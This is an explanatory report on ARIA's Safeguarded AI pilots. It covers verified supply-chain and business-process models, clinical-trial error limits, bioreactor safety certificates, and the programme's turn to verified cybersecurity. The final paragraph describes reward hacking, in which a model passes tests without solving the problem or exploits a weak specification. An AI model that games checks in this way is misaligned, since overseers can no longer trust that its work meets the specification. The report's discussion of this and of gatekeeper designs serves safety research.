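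In the simplest version, a customer's tank starts with 42 units of nitrogen and can hold 54. Use and evaporation lower the level one unit at a time. At 15 units the supplier places an order, and a tanker later brings 12 more. The tokens have only finitely many arrangements, so software can list every state the model can reach and prove that a particular state never occurs.

This kind of check can expose a bad rule. Suppose the supplier instead reorders whenever the customer has used 8 units, without counting evaporation. If enough nitrogen evaporates, the tank empties before the count reaches 8. The count then stays below 8, so the supplier never reorders and the production line never restarts.

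The next version adds delays. One customer's tank loses about 0.96 units an hour, 0.80 through use and 0.16 through evaporation, so its final 16 units run out in about 17 hours. If the only tanker has just left for another site, it may need 9 hours to get there, 4 to return to the depot and 6 to reach the first customer. That makes 19 hours, by which time the tank may be empty.

HASH then attaches data to the tokens, so that an oxygen tanker can't fill an order for nitrogen, and lets gas levels and pressures change continuously. It also adds disruptions, with the supplier's plant failing every 90 hours on average, a deliberately exaggerated rate, and needing 24 hours to restart. During the restart, tankers have to come from a more distant plant and take almost twice as long. Mariken Everdij and Henk Blom, of the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR, developed this kind of extended Petri net in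 the early 2000s to estimate the risk of mid-air collisions.

The extra realism makes proofs harder. If a gas level can be any real number, the model has infinitely many states and software can no longer list them all. HASH calls formal guarantees for such models an open research problem. Simulation can still estimate how often a tank runs dry, with special sampling methods when the event is very rare, but it does not prove a bound. In the most detailed nitrogen model, customers use gas at a constant rate, so the model leaves out uncertain demand, which is often the main difficulty in stocking medicines.

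### Limiting shortages as well as cost

A hypothetical warehouse illustrates how uncertain demand affects a guarantee. Weekly demand for a medicine averages 100 packs with a standard deviation of 20, and a delivery takes four weeks. The planner orders more when stock falls to a fixed reorder point, $R$. The warehouse runs out before the delivery arrives if total demand over those four weeks, $D$, is greater than $R$.

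Established inventory theory can choose $R$ by comparing costs. In its simplest form, the newsvendor model, the cheapest choice satisfies

$$\Pr(D\le R)=\frac{c_u}{c_u+c_o}$$

where $c_u$ is the cost of each pack the warehouse is short and $c_o$ is the cost of each spare pack. Sanabria (2026), in *Supply Chain Networks*, extends this approach to networks with several levels of suppliers and warehouses. If a missing pack costs the company £9 in lost profit and a spare pack costs £1, the formula gives 90%. The cheapest policy would then leave the warehouse short before one delivery in ten. The company could add the harm to patients to $c_u$, but it would have to put a price on that harm.

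A safety specification can limit shortages directly:

$$\forall M\in I:\quad \Pr\nolimits_M(D>R)\le 1\%$$

Here $M$ is one possible pattern of demand, and $I$ contains every pattern that the world model allows. An AI system could look for the cheapest plan that stays within this 1% limit on shortages.

Suppose that the modeller assumes that demand is normally distributed and that the weeks are independent. A busy week then often offsets a quiet one. The standard deviation over four weeks is $\sqrt4\times20=40$, so the reorder point is

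$$R=400+2.33\times40\approx493$$

At 493 packs, the warehouse avoids a shortage 99% of the time. But a flu outbreak could raise demand in all four weeks, and a mild winter could lower it in all four. In the extreme case the weeks move together completely, and the standard deviation over four weeks is $4\times20=80$. The same rule now gives

$$\Pr(D\le493)=\Phi\left(\frac{93}{80}\right)\approx88\%$$

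where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Each week on its own looks exactly as it did before. The calculation is right in both cases, but the first world model was wrong. A proof checker would still accept a certificate for 493 packs, because the certificate covers only independent weeks.

The shortages also get larger. With independent weeks, the warehouse is short by an average of about 0.14 packs per delivery, counting deliveries with no shortage. When the weeks move together, the average is about 4.8 packs. The probability of a shortage rises 12-fold, while the expected number of missing packs rises about 36-fold. A limit on probability alone ignores the size of a shortage, so a specification for an essential medicine should probably also limit the number of missing packs.

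A cautious modeller could include every correlation between 0 and 1 in $I$. The reorder point would then need to be about 586 packs, which doubles the safety stock (the stock held above average demand) from 93 packs to 186. The extra packs take up space and tie up money, and some may expire. HASH notes that many customers refuse medicines without a minimum remaining shelf life, such as six months.

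Sales records can narrow the range. If four-week totals have a standard deviation near 80 instead of 40, demand is clearly not independent from week to week. But a year of records gives only 13 separate four-week totals, and demand that is independent in ordinary years may move together in an epidemic. The delivery time is also uncertain. If a closed port stretches it to six weeks, average demand during the wait is 600 packs, and a reorder point of 493 will almost certainly lead to a shortage, even if weekly demand is independent.

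### Validating AI in business processes

Researchers often describe a business process as a Petri net too. The activities are transitions, and a token can represent one case, such as a customer's claim for a refund. *An Ontological Analysis of Business Process Modeling and Execution* (2019) calls such a net a workflow net, and *Proving Regulatory Compliance* (2021) says it has a single start and a single end. A refund process might start when the claim arrives and end when the company pays or refuses it, with checks and approvals in between.

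BPAI was about business process intelligence, software that uses a company's records to analyse and improve its processes. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI for business* describes a plan to build probabilistic models of processes, analyse automated tools with a program called PRISM, and evaluate the tools against safety benchmarks. Parker co-created PRISM, a model checker, which explores a mathematical model to calculate, for example, the highest probability that a process gets stuck.

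To validate an AI system that can approve refunds, for example, the team would therefore want a bound on how often it pays one without the required check, including in sequences of events that the records don't contain. Replaying old cases and counting correct answers would not provide this. As with the warehouse, the bound would apply to the modelled process, so it may not hold in the real office if employees regularly skip a step that the model treats as compulsory.

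Oxford's announcement sets out aims and names no industrial partner. The closest published result is a method in *Model Checking Probabilistic Multiparty Session Types* (Junge, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Yoshida, Parker and Joseph Paulus, all BPAI members, co-wrote the paper, and HASH had said in 2025 that Yoshida would develop probabilistic session types for SAILS. A session type is a formal description of which messages a program may send and receive, and in what order. Mismatched expectations can cause a deadlock, as when the purchasing department waits for a quality report while the quality department waits for an order number.

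One of their examples has a worker program that tells a counter to go up or down. Each switch to counting down has a 10% chance of failing and leaving the programs stuck. Each switch back up has a 20% chance of ending the session properly. The data decide when the worker switches, but the session type leaves the data out and allows any timing. In the worst case the worker keeps switching until the session either ends or gets stuck. If $x$ is the probability that it avoids getting stuck, then

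$$x=0.9\,(0.2+0.8x)$$

which gives $x=9/14$, or about 64%. This is a lower bound, and it holds however the data turn out, as long as every program eventually gets its turn. ARIA's form of guarantee has the same structure.

Junge and colleagues built the method into a tool called Prose, which translates session types into models for PRISM. They prove that the translation preserves the behaviour of the types. On a laptop, most of their 12 benchmarks took about 0.6 seconds, and the largest, with 19,579 states, took about 1.3 seconds. Because the session types leave out data, PRISM could also handle larger programs, though the resulting bound was lower than the true probability. In a series of increasingly large programs, PRISM ran out of memory from the fourteenth onwards when it checked the programs directly, but it could check their session types up to the thirtieth.

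This is progress on the mathematics that BPAI needed, but the benchmarks are standard protocols and puzzles, such as a login procedure and the Monty Hall problem. They show little about a company with hundreds of exceptions and undocumented habits, and none of them contains an AI system whose decisions need checking.

### What AI was expected to add

Both projects entered fields with decades of earlier work. The reorder calculation needs no AI, and planners can already adjust it for correlated demand. *The Development, Implementation, and Application of a Probabilistic Risk Assessment Framework* (2025), by nuclear engineers at North Carolina State University, applies their field's methods to shortages. Dijkman, of Eindhoven University of Technology, offers SimPN, free software for simulating business processes with Petri nets. Petrinaut, the open-source editor and simulator that HASH developed,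 can also be used for this.

Formal checking of processes is also established. *Modelling and Analysis of Supply Chains using Product Time Petri Nets* (2026) adds time limits to the diagrams. Lubat (2026) contributed *SupplyChain*, an industrial model with several suppliers and a central factory, to an annual contest for model checkers. *Logic Mining from Process Logs* (2025) automatically derives formal specifications from event records, including those of a hospital billing system, and checks them with software.

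*Proving Regulatory Compliance* shows that checking whether a process always obeys even one sufficiently expressive rule is coNP-complete. Confirming that a particular route through the process breaks the rule is easy, but no known method can always show quickly that no route breaks it. AI could help search for proofs, although the worst cases would remain hard.

HASH focuses more on writing the models. Vilkinsons told ARIA that a supply chain that looks like a 10-step process may have 50 steps and 20 branches. Specialists take a long time to draw such a model by hand. HASH's assistant turns a plain-language description into a Petri net, then uses errors found by formal checks to correct its draft. The checks can catch a process that gets stuck, but not a false assumption that the weeks are independent, so planners would still have to review the assumptions.

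AI was also supposed to make decisions itself. *AUTOBIZ*, by De Giacomo, Dumas and colleagues, describes autonomous business processes, in which software takes the initiative within defined constraints instead of only making suggestions. In a drug supply chain today, each department optimises its own part and negotiates the rest in meetings. A controller might instead consider production, transport and stock together, which HASH expects to prevent solutions that save one product by causing a shortage of another.

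Conventional optimisation can also plan across several departments if someone builds the model, so a learned controller's benefit would have to come from speed, scale or better decisions. HASH's pilots could test this by giving the controller and a well-tuned conventional planner the same order records and simulated disruptions. If both had to meet the same limit on shortages, the difference in stock and transport costs would show what the AI added.

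## Clinical trials and drug manufacturing

ARIA funded two projects on medicines. Lindus Health and Oxford worked on designing clinical trials. A team at Birmingham worked with the drug company AstraZeneca on making every batch of a biopharmaceutical, a medicine produced by living cells, to the same standard. Clinical trials suit a gatekeeper unusually well because regulators already expect a numerical limit on one kind of error.

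### The limit that regulators already set

A false positive occurs when a trial finds an effect that the drug doesn't have. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards, treats 5% as the conventional maximum in its guideline on trial statistics. The 5% usually covers mistakes in both directions, so the chance of declaring a useless drug beneficial is half as large. Written like ARIA's guarantee, the requirement is

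$$\forall \theta\in\Theta_0:\quad \Pr\nolimits_\theta(\text{the trial declares the drug beneficial})\le 2.5\%$$

Here $\Theta_0$ contains every situation in which the drug has no benefit. In one, 20% of patients recover with or without the drug, and in another, 60% do. The limit must hold in all of them because nobody knows the true recovery rate before the trial starts.

Regulators also employ statisticians who know how to check such limits, so an applied team in this field would have less to explain than a team presenting a proof certificate to a grid company.

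### Looking at the data five times

Companies that run trials like to check the results early so they can stop the trial if the drug clearly works or harms people. But each check is another opportunity to mistake a chance result for a real effect.

Suppose a trial enrols 500 patients, and a statistician tests for a difference between drug and placebo after every 100. If the drug does nothing, each test has a 5% chance of finding a difference anyway. A company that stops at the first positive test will have a false positive rate of about 14%.

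To see where this figure comes from, let $X_1,\dots,X_5$ be the differences between drug and placebo in each group of 100 patients, rescaled so that each follows a standard bell curve if the drug does nothing. At look number $k$, the statistician combines all the data so far:

$$Z_k=\frac{X_1+\dots+X_k}{\sqrt{k}}$$

The trial gives a false positive if any of the five values of $Z_k$ is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Five independent tests would give at least one false positive $1-0.95^5\approx 22.6\%$ of the time. These tests share data, so their false positives often coincide, and a numerical calculation gives a rate of 14.2%. Ten tests would raise the rate to about 19%.

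A stricter threshold fixes this. If the statistician stops only when $Z_k$ is above 2.41 or below −2.41, each test has a 1.6% chance of a false positive, and the chance over all five looks returns to 5%. The British statistician Stuart Pocock published such thresholds in 1977.

Because the company looks at the results early, a result that chance would produce 3% of the time doesn't count as a success in this trial, though it would in a trial with one look. To keep an 80% chance of detecting the same real effect, the company must also be ready to enrol about 615 patients instead of 500, although it will often stop well before that. A later scheme, by Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming, requires extremely strong evidence at the first look and relaxes the threshold to about 4.1% at the last. It raises the maximum number of patients by only about 3%.

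Software can already check some claims of this kind. *StatClaim* (Manathunga, 2026) presents a language for writing a study protocol as a program. On request, the software constructs proofs about false positives or about power, the chance of detecting a real effect, and checks them with Lean, a program for verifying mathematics. The software supports some plans with early stopping. The proofs hold only under stated assumptions, and they don't apply if a company adds a look at the data that wasn't in the plan. The clinical case study encodes only part of a published analysis plan. Still, Manathunga has automated something close to the last step of a gatekeeper for trials.

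### Trials that change as they run

An adaptive trial changes according to rules its designers write in advance. It may assign more patients to the treatment that is doing better, enrol more people if results vary more than expected, or drop a dose that is doing badly.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published guidance on adaptive designs in 2019, and the ICH followed with a draft guideline in 2025. Both bodies accept adaptive trials but expect the company to plan any changes to the trial beforehand, limit the chance of a wrong conclusion, estimate the drug's effect reliably, and keep interim results away from people whose behaviour they could influence. When no formula gives the false positive rate, companies can estimate it by simulating the trial many thousands of times. A proof that covered every plausible recovery and drop-out rate would improve on these simulations.

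Changing the allocation during a trial can make a useless drug seem to help. In a hypothetical trial of 200 patients, the designers split the first 100 equally between the drug and a placebo, and 40% of each group recover. They then give the drug to 80 of the next 100 patients. By then it is summer, and 60% of patients in both groups recover. In total, 68 of the 130 patients on the drug have recovered (52%), but only 32 of the 70 on placebo (46%). The drug seems to help because more of its patients joined in summer. Comparing the groups within each half shows no difference between them. A proof that assumed a constant recovery rate would not reveal this problem.

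Other changes are much easier to make safe. Suppose an AI system may choose the size of the second half of a trial after seeing the first. The statistician calculates $Z_1$ from the first patients and $Z_2$ from the new patients alone, then combines them with weights fixed before the trial:

$$Z=\sqrt{\tfrac12}\,Z_1+\sqrt{\tfrac12}\,Z_2$$

If the drug does nothing, $Z_2$ follows the standard bell curve however many patients the AI system chose, as long as each half is reasonably large and the system chose the number before seeing those patients' results. $Z$ then follows the same curve, and a threshold of 1.96 keeps the chance of a false claim of benefit at 2.5%.

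This proof doesn't depend on how the AI system works, so the system can be a black box, which is what Dalrymple wanted from a gatekeeper. The method loses some efficiency, however. If the system makes the second half of the trial four times as large as planned, each later patient counts only half as much as each earlier one.

### Where an AI designer could help

The designer of a clinical trial has to choose the doses, the number of patients, when to analyse the interim data and who may take part. An AI system could try far more combinations of these choices than a person. *Revolutionizing Clinical Trials*, a 2025 manifesto, lists the main gains as ending unsafe or ineffective treatments sooner, bringing good ones to market faster and cutting costs.

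Language models are not yet reliable enough to design clinical trials unsupervised. *TrialDesignBench* (2026) tests them on dose-finding studies, usually the first trials of a drug in people. Every model failed to match the reference designs, and the models could be confidently wrong. The references follow one expert workflow, so a different design isn't necessarily bad, but a company would have to check it to find out.

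For a dose-finding rule, part of that check is simple arithmetic. Suppose the rule is to raise the dose if none of the first three patients has a severe reaction. If half of all patients would react at the current dose, the probability of raising it is $0.5^3=12.5\%$. If 30% would react, the probability is $0.7^3\approx34\%$. A specification could limit this risk for every reaction rate above some level, and a small program could check whether a proposed rule meets the limit.

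Eligibility rules are harder because their meaning can be ambiguous. A protocol might exclude anyone who had a heart attack "in the last six months" without saying whether to count back from the consent form or from the first dose. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026) has two AI agents independently translate real eligibility criteria into formal code, then measures how far their readings agree. It warns that verified code can still misclassify patients, because the proof checks the program against a specification that may itself be a misreading of the criteria.

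The same division between proof and assumption runs through the whole design:

| Part of the design | What a proof could establish | What the proof would have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Looks and thresholds | A limit on false positives | Nobody adds a look or changes the main outcome afterwards |
| Number of patients | The chance of detecting an effect of a given size | How much patients' results vary and how many drop out |
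| Dose rule | The risk of going past a dose with a given reaction rate | Reactions appear in time and staff record them |
| Eligibility | The program applies the written rules exactly | The rules mean what the doctors intended and the records are accurate |

Even if the calculations are correct, a trial's result can be misleading if patients drop out. For example, a trial might test a useless drug that upsets the stomach, with 100 patients in the drug group and 100 in the placebo group. Fifty in each group recover, but 20 of the drug patients who aren't recovering drop out. An analysis of only the patients who finished would find a recovery rate of 62.5% (50 of 80) with the drug and 50% with placebo. To avoid this, statisticians usually count everyone originally assigned to each group, but they then have to make an assumption about the 20 missing results.

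Mathematics also can't make a trial's results apply to people who were excluded from it. Trials typically exclude more than 75% of patients, according to *Revolutionizing Clinical Trials* (2025). A limit on false positives protects against chance findings among the participants, but doctors often give the drug to a much wider group.

Regulators have started to say what they expect of AI in this work, and *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (2026) summarises two of the main documents. FDA guidance from 2025 emphasises assessing an AI model's credibility in its context of use, meaning the particular question the model helps to answer. The 2026 principles from the FDA and the European Medicines Agency add human-centred design, documentation, and checks throughout the model's life.

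In its draft guidance, the FDA judges a model's risk by how much the model influences a decision and how serious a mistake would be. By that standard, an AI system that suggests a trial design for statisticians to verify should need less evidence than one that decides during the trial who gets the drug. A proof certificate could be part of that evidence, as in a carmaker's safety case.

### The Lindus Health project

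Lindus Health said its customers struggle with fragmented, inefficient trial design, which causes errors and wastes data from earlier trials. Its project with Nobuko Yoshida's group at Oxford aimed to build an AI-assisted system that recommends best practices to researchers, with verifiable guarantees. The company expected shorter set-up times, lower costs and greater accuracy. It has a direct commercial interest in all three because it charges a fixed price for each study and is paid as the study reaches milestones.

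"Best practice" would need a more exact definition before anyone could prove that a recommendation meets it. A limit on false positives is precise enough, but a recommendation to use the outcome measure that worked best in similar trials is not, since people can disagree about which trials were similar and why the measure worked. The company's announcement does not specify which kind of recommendation the guarantees would cover.

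The April 2025 announcement of the project contains no world model, safety specification or evaluation, and no published result can yet be tied to the project. Lindus Health was using a related tool that year. *AI Workgroup Meeting 5 Summary* (2025), from CTTI, a partnership that works to improve clinical trials, records that Ece Kavalci of Lindus Health and colleagues presented an AI-assisted way of configuring studies, but it doesn't connect this work with ARIA. Participants saw value in using AI to translate protocols into structured logic, which is close to what a gatekeeper needs. They also repeatedly asked for updated guidance on validation and noted that people apply the label "AI" to everything from fixed rules to generative models.

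In a fair evaluation, the system and experienced statisticians would work from the same trial briefs. Evaluators could compare the time each took, the number of patients each design needed, and how often reviewers later found errors. The statisticians should have their usual design software, which already calculates thresholds for repeated looks at the data.

### How a bioreactor works

ARIA's 2024 call suggested a different pharmaceutical problem, monitoring and tuning bioreactors. A bioreactor is a tank in which living cells produce a medicine. For monoclonal antibodies, which treat cancers and autoimmune diseases, the cells usually come from a line originally taken from a Chinese hamster's ovary.

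Sensors continuously measure temperature, acidity and dissolved oxygen. Standard controllers respond to the current error, how long it has lasted and how quickly it is changing. If oxygen drops, for example, the controller lets in more gas or stirs faster. These controllers are the baseline and are good at keeping a single variable steady.

Feeding the cells is harder. Too little glucose starves them, and too much can make them produce lactate, which slows growth. Operators often have to take a sample to measure nutrients, waste and the number of living cells, so they learn about problems late. They must also keep product quality within limits, including glycosylation, the pattern of sugar chains attached to an antibody, which can affect how well the antibody works. *A predictive modular approach to constraint satisfaction under uncertainty* (2025) applies predictive control to this problem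 in continuous antibody production.

A learned controller might coordinate all these decisions. However, Wang, Kontoravdi and Del Rio Chanona note in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Bioprocess Optimization with Historical Data* that training one on a live process takes a great many interactions. The University of Maryland's *New reinforcement learning framework for biopharmaceutical manufacturing* adds that experiments are slow and expensive, which leaves manufacturers with very little data. Most of the training therefore has to happen in a simulator, and *Reinforcement Learning for Batch-to-Batch Bioprocess Optimisation* warns that a model of a living process usually differs from the real plant.

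### Proving that the tank stays within limits

A barrier certificate is a function that proves a system can never reach an unsafe state. It assigns a number $B$ to every state. In the basic version that Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, describe, there must be some level $\delta$ such that:

- $B$ is at most $\delta$ in every permitted starting state;
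- $B$ is above $\delta$, by a fixed margin, in every unsafe state;
- if $B$ is at most $\delta$ now, it will be at most $\delta$ at the next step, whatever disturbance the model allows.

The system starts on the safe side of the level and no single step can take it across, so it stays there for ever.

An invented example uses the temperature of the tank. Let $x$ be the number of degrees above or below 37°C. Each minute the controller removes half the error, while the cells and the surrounding air can push the temperature up or down by at most 0.2°C:

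$$x_{t+1}=\tfrac12 x_t+w_t,\qquad |w_t|\le 0.2$$

The tank starts within 0.3°C of the target, and an error of 1°C or more is unsafe. With $B(x)=|x|$ and $\delta=0.4$, the first two conditions hold. The third also holds, because if the error is at most 0.4°C now, it is at most $0.5\times0.4+0.2=0.4$°C a minute later. The tank therefore never reaches the unsafe range.

The proof assumes that the controller always works. If the heating and cooling fail when the error is 0.4°C, the tank could be a full degree off after three minutes. The proof also assumes a hard limit on each disturbance. If disturbances follow a bell curve instead, a very large one is always possible, and no certificate of this kind can exist. For that case, Dalrymple's thesis uses supermartingales, which put an upper bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state.

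Mirco Giacobbe, one of the two academics who lead the Birmingham work, studies such certificates. In *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2024) train a neural network to propose a certificate and then check it by symbolic reasoning. Earlier methods treated time as separate steps, but theirs works in continuous time, which suits a tank where chemical reactions run continuously. They tested it on standard benchmark problems rather than a drug factory, and the paper came out before the AstraZeneca project began. According to ARIA, Giacobbe also leads a theory project on supermartingales in the same programme.

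Finding a certificate for a whole bioreactor would be far harder than finding one for its temperature. Alavi and colleagues explain that many existing methods need an impractical amount of computation as the number of variables grows. Their method certified a network of oscillators with 13,659 variables, but it requires the system to be monotone, meaning that raising one variable never lowers any variable later. A bioreactor is not monotone, because more cells now means less glucose later. Mathematicians can embed such a system in a larger monotone one, but the resulting limits may be too loose to be useful.

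Whether the model's limits are true also depends on the biology. Suppose an operator tops up the glucose to 5 grams per litre every day, and the world model sets a limit of 3 grams per litre on what the cells can consume before the next feed. In the model, the level provably never drops below 2. If one batch of cells grows unexpectedly fast and consumes 4.5, the level falls to 0.5 and the cells may start to starve. The error is in the limit rather than the algebra, so the operator needed more data on how fast the cells can grow or a quicker way to measure glucose.

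### What the Birmingham and AstraZeneca team worked on

The project began on 27 January 2025, and the University of Birmingham's *Safeguarded AI TA3* record lists it as active until 30 November 2027, 20 months after ARIA originally planned to stop funding the pilots.

Two job adverts give the best account of the work. The first was for a formal methods researcher to write models and algorithms for biopharmaceutical manufacturing with formal safety specifications. The University of Birmingham wanted guarantees for random processes with very large or continuous state spaces, which fits Giacobbe's research. The second, the University of Birmingham's *Research Fellow* (2025), was for a scientist at AstraZeneca's Cambridge site to measure how proteins degrade and help predict their shelf life. AstraZeneca was therefore providing laboratory access and new data, which is closer involvement by a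 likely user than is documented for most of the other projects.

None of the adverts mentions a bioreactor. A third advert, which closed in July 2026, was closer to control work. In it, the University of Birmingham sought someone to combine physical models with data-driven methods for biopharmaceutical processes. No published model, certificate or test result from the project has been found, so outsiders cannot judge whether a proof works on a real manufacturing process.

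Shelf life suits a guarantee quite well. *What Quality Engineers Need to Know about Degradation Models* (2025) defines it as the time until a quality such as potency or purity reaches a set threshold, which is already a specification. Scientists often speed up the test by storing samples in warmer conditions and then use the Arrhenius equation to estimate how fast the product degrades in a fridge:

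$$k=A\,e^{-E/(RT)}$$

Here $k$ is the rate of degradation, $T$ is the absolute temperature, $A$ and $R$ are constants, and the activation energy $E$ measures how strongly the rate depends on temperature.

Suppose a protein loses 1 percentage point of its potency a month at 25°C and expires once it has lost 5 points. With an activation energy of 80 kilojoules per mole, it degrades about 10 times more slowly at 5°C and lasts about 51 months. If the measurements are consistent with any activation energy from 60 to 100 kilojoules per mole, the shelf life could be anywhere from 28 to 91 months. A gatekeeper would have to reject a labelled shelf life of 36 months, even though the best estimate is about 51.

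This calculation assumes that the drug degrades through one simple reaction. Some biological medicines degrade in several steps, according to *Bayesian modeling of predictive stability under generalized Arrhenius non-linear kinetics* (2026), and a short test might miss a step that starts late. The same paper describes a case in which scientists accurately predicted a vaccine's protein concentration at two years from six months of data. But under the ICH's stability guideline, the supporting data for such products should cover the whole proposed shelf life. *Bayesian hierarchical model predicts biopharmaceutical stability indicators and shelf life* likewise says that prediction would save development time and testing, but that validation and real-time data would still be necessary.

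AstraZeneca could use a good prediction to choose between versions of a drug, or decide how to store it, while the real samples are still ageing. Any samples the team refrigerated in mid-2025 would be about 29 months old when the project ends, which is long enough to check a two-year forecast but not a three-year one.

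## Why the second round was cancelled

In early 2026, ARIA cancelled the second round and turned the applied strand towards cybersecurity, mainly because AI had advanced faster than the programme's plan assumed. In its call for applications, ARIA had planned to open the second round about a year after the first (ARIA, 2024). It had left the building of working controllers to that round, so none of the pilot teams had to produce one.

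### Two cancellations a few months apart

ARIA stopped the machine-learning strand first. Applications for its £18 million grant were due by 1 October 2025. Shortly before they closed, Dalrymple told colleagues that he would more likely than not reject every applicant. He thought frontier models would soon acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway, which made a dedicated team much less valuable. In his interview with ARIA, published on 28 November, he recalls that the chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", and that the chief executive agreed. If the deadline hadn't moved, ARIA probably made the decision in September.

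Phase 2 of the applied strand ended after the changes of November 2025. ARIA announced the cancellation between 1 January and 25 March 2026. The notice is undated, but it describes the machine-learning announcement as an update from "late last year", so ARIA must have written it in 2026. A check by Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, found the notice already in place on 25 March. An entry on the site groups the cancellation with the November changes, but Dalrymple doesn't mention it in the November interview, as an automated check by Longterm Wiki (2026) also found.

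The leadership changed at about the same time. Kathleen Fisher was due to become ARIA's chief executive in February, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update* (2025). By the end of April, Dalrymple had handed the programme over to Ammann and stayed on as technical adviser. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) presents such handovers as routine, since directors usually serve three years and Dalrymple had served almost that long.

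The new direction resembles Fisher's earlier work leading HACMS, the American research programme that ARIA now cites as its main precedent for verified software. But Dalrymple had already proposed a cybersecurity demonstration in November, before she arrived. Nothing public shows whether she was in post when ARIA dropped Phase 2.

Ammann's revised thesis followed in May 2026, and on 20 May ARIA opened a £20 million call for cybersecurity projects. By October it was funding eight projects with £22 million.

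### Why open availability weakened the plan

ARIA gives two reasons for the change. The first is that frontier AI advanced faster than ARIA had projected. Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous year was more capable than he had expected, and that measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, confirmed this. He changed his mind because of a trend across four or five models, and a single surprising release would not have been enough.

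The second reason is that ARIA now rejects the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available", which its original plan had allowed for. Dual-use AI has both helpful and harmful applications. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can help the owner fix them or a criminal exploit them.

ARIA wanted the power grid and drug factory demonstrations to show a safer way of giving customers access to powerful AI, which it called a deployment API. An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's software use a model. Customers can ask for almost anything through a general-purpose chat API, so the developer has to catch harmful requests as they arrive. With a deployment API, a grid company would presumably submit a world model and a safety specification, and get back a battery controller with a proof certificate. It would never deal directly with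 the AI model that designed the controller.

Such an interface limits misuse only if it is the main way to reach the model. Suppose 100 people want to misuse a powerful model, and ten would succeed through an ordinary chat service. If the developer offers only the deployment API, perhaps none succeed. If the developer also sells chat access, all 100 can use that instead, and ten succeed. The grid company still gets a safer controller, but the public gets little protection from misuse.

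Open availability also made Dalrymple's political goal harder to reach. He had hoped that successful demonstrations would build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers. Ammann writes in the 2026 thesis that timely international consensus on this has become less likely. She therefore emphasised resilience, which means making important systems harder to damage, whichever models an attacker can use.

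"Falsifying" is a rather strong word for ARIA to use about the hypothesis. Developers have released some dangerous models, but they may still hold back some later ones or switch off the most dangerous abilities. If they hold back a future model, a deployment API could again be a good way to offer its benefits.

### What HACMS achieved and what it cost

DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems) from 2012 to 2017. Its researchers built flight-control software, including some for a manned helicopter, with mathematical proofs of important security properties. Expert attackers then tried to break in and failed. One verified component was the seL4 microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart.

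This is better evidence than most of the applied pilots could produce, because the researchers tested real vehicles against people trying to defeat them. The drawback was the labour required. According to ARIA, verifying seL4's 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years. At that rate, a million lines would take about 2,900 person-years, and the true figure may be higher because proof effort has tended to grow faster than system size.

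ARIA is betting that AI can now do most of this work. Its call cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications. Off-the-shelf language models wrote programs with valid proofs for 82% of the tasks in the Dafny language, 44% in Verus/Rust and 27% in Lean. The benchmark supplied the specifications, so it doesn't measure whether AI can decide what a program should do.

Ammann gives a more practical example in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*. The organisation behind Lean used general-purpose AI to produce a Lean translation of zlib, a compression library found in almost every computer. It then proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data.

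This is impressive, but a program that copied every file without shrinking it would satisfy the same theorem. The theorem also doesn't cover a malicious file that an attacker has written without using the compressor. Ammann acknowledges that getting specifications and assumptions right for real systems "remains genuinely hard".

### A firewall for infrastructure

In November 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to secure links between two fixed points. A firewall checks incoming messages and lets through only those that are allowed. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once used dedicated wires for many of their connections, but some of these now run over the internet, which gives attackers a way in.

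Suppose a water company sends commands from its control room to a distant pumping station. A simple specification for the firewall at the station might be

$$\forall m:\quad \text{the firewall passes command } c \text{ on to the pump}\;\Rightarrow\;\text{the control room sent } c$$

where $m$ is any sequence of incoming messages. The world model is far simpler than one for a power grid. A grid modeller has to decide which combinations of weather and demand are plausible. The firewall's modeller can allow the attacker to send anything at all, so there is no windless week to forget. ARIA makes this argument for what it calls "pure cyber", meaning attacks that work only by sending bits through wires.

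An attacker could still record a genuine command to open a valve and send it again an hour later. The specification in this example would let the copy through because the control room did once send that command. A better specification would let each command through only once. The proof would also have to assume that nobody can break the encryption or steal the company's keys.

ARIA's argument excludes attacks that rely on tricking employees, badly configured equipment or tampering with suppliers. ARIA estimates that the rest, "pure cyber", accounts for only 30 to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks. A perfect firewall would also deliver a genuine but unsafe command, such as an order from an AI controller in the control room to run the pump dry. The firewall therefore complements a gatekeeper for the pumps but can't replace one.

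### Feedback every eight weeks

Dalrymple preferred software partly because people find out sooner whether it works. He expected AI to change society sooner than he had once thought, so the programme needed results earlier. ARIA built the cybersecurity call around quick feedback. Each "blue team" spends six weeks building and verifying a component, and an independent "red team" then attacks it for a week. In the eighth week, the blue team studies the attacks and chooses a new target. Seven or eight of these cycles fit between 1 September 2026 and the end of November 2027.

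One of ARIA's sample targets is SSH, the standard tool for logging in to remote servers. A team could start with the code that reads incoming messages and checks who is logging in, then work up to replacing today's SSH servers completely. Another target is the software that decides which devices may connect through WireGuard, a system for encrypted private networks. In both cases, the first version would be useful on its own, and later versions would show how far AI-assisted proof can go.

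A red team might find the repeated-command gap in the firewall's specification within a week, while bridge engineers could wait decades for a flood to expose a hazard missing from their world model. The difference is smaller for some of the other pilots, since a grid controller can go through thousands of simulated days in a few minutes and a network operator sees every night whether its sleeping cells caused an overload. Finding out whether a model is right about rare events takes longer. Software has rare events too, and a week without a successful attack can't rule out a flaw that a better attacker would find.

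Another reason Dalrymple expected quick progress was that AI companies want difficult tasks to train their next models on, and a proof checker can score the answers reliably. A model may learn to pass tests without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. This is harder when the model has to prove that its program works in every case. A model could still exploit a weak specification, much as the copying program satisfies the theorem about zlib.

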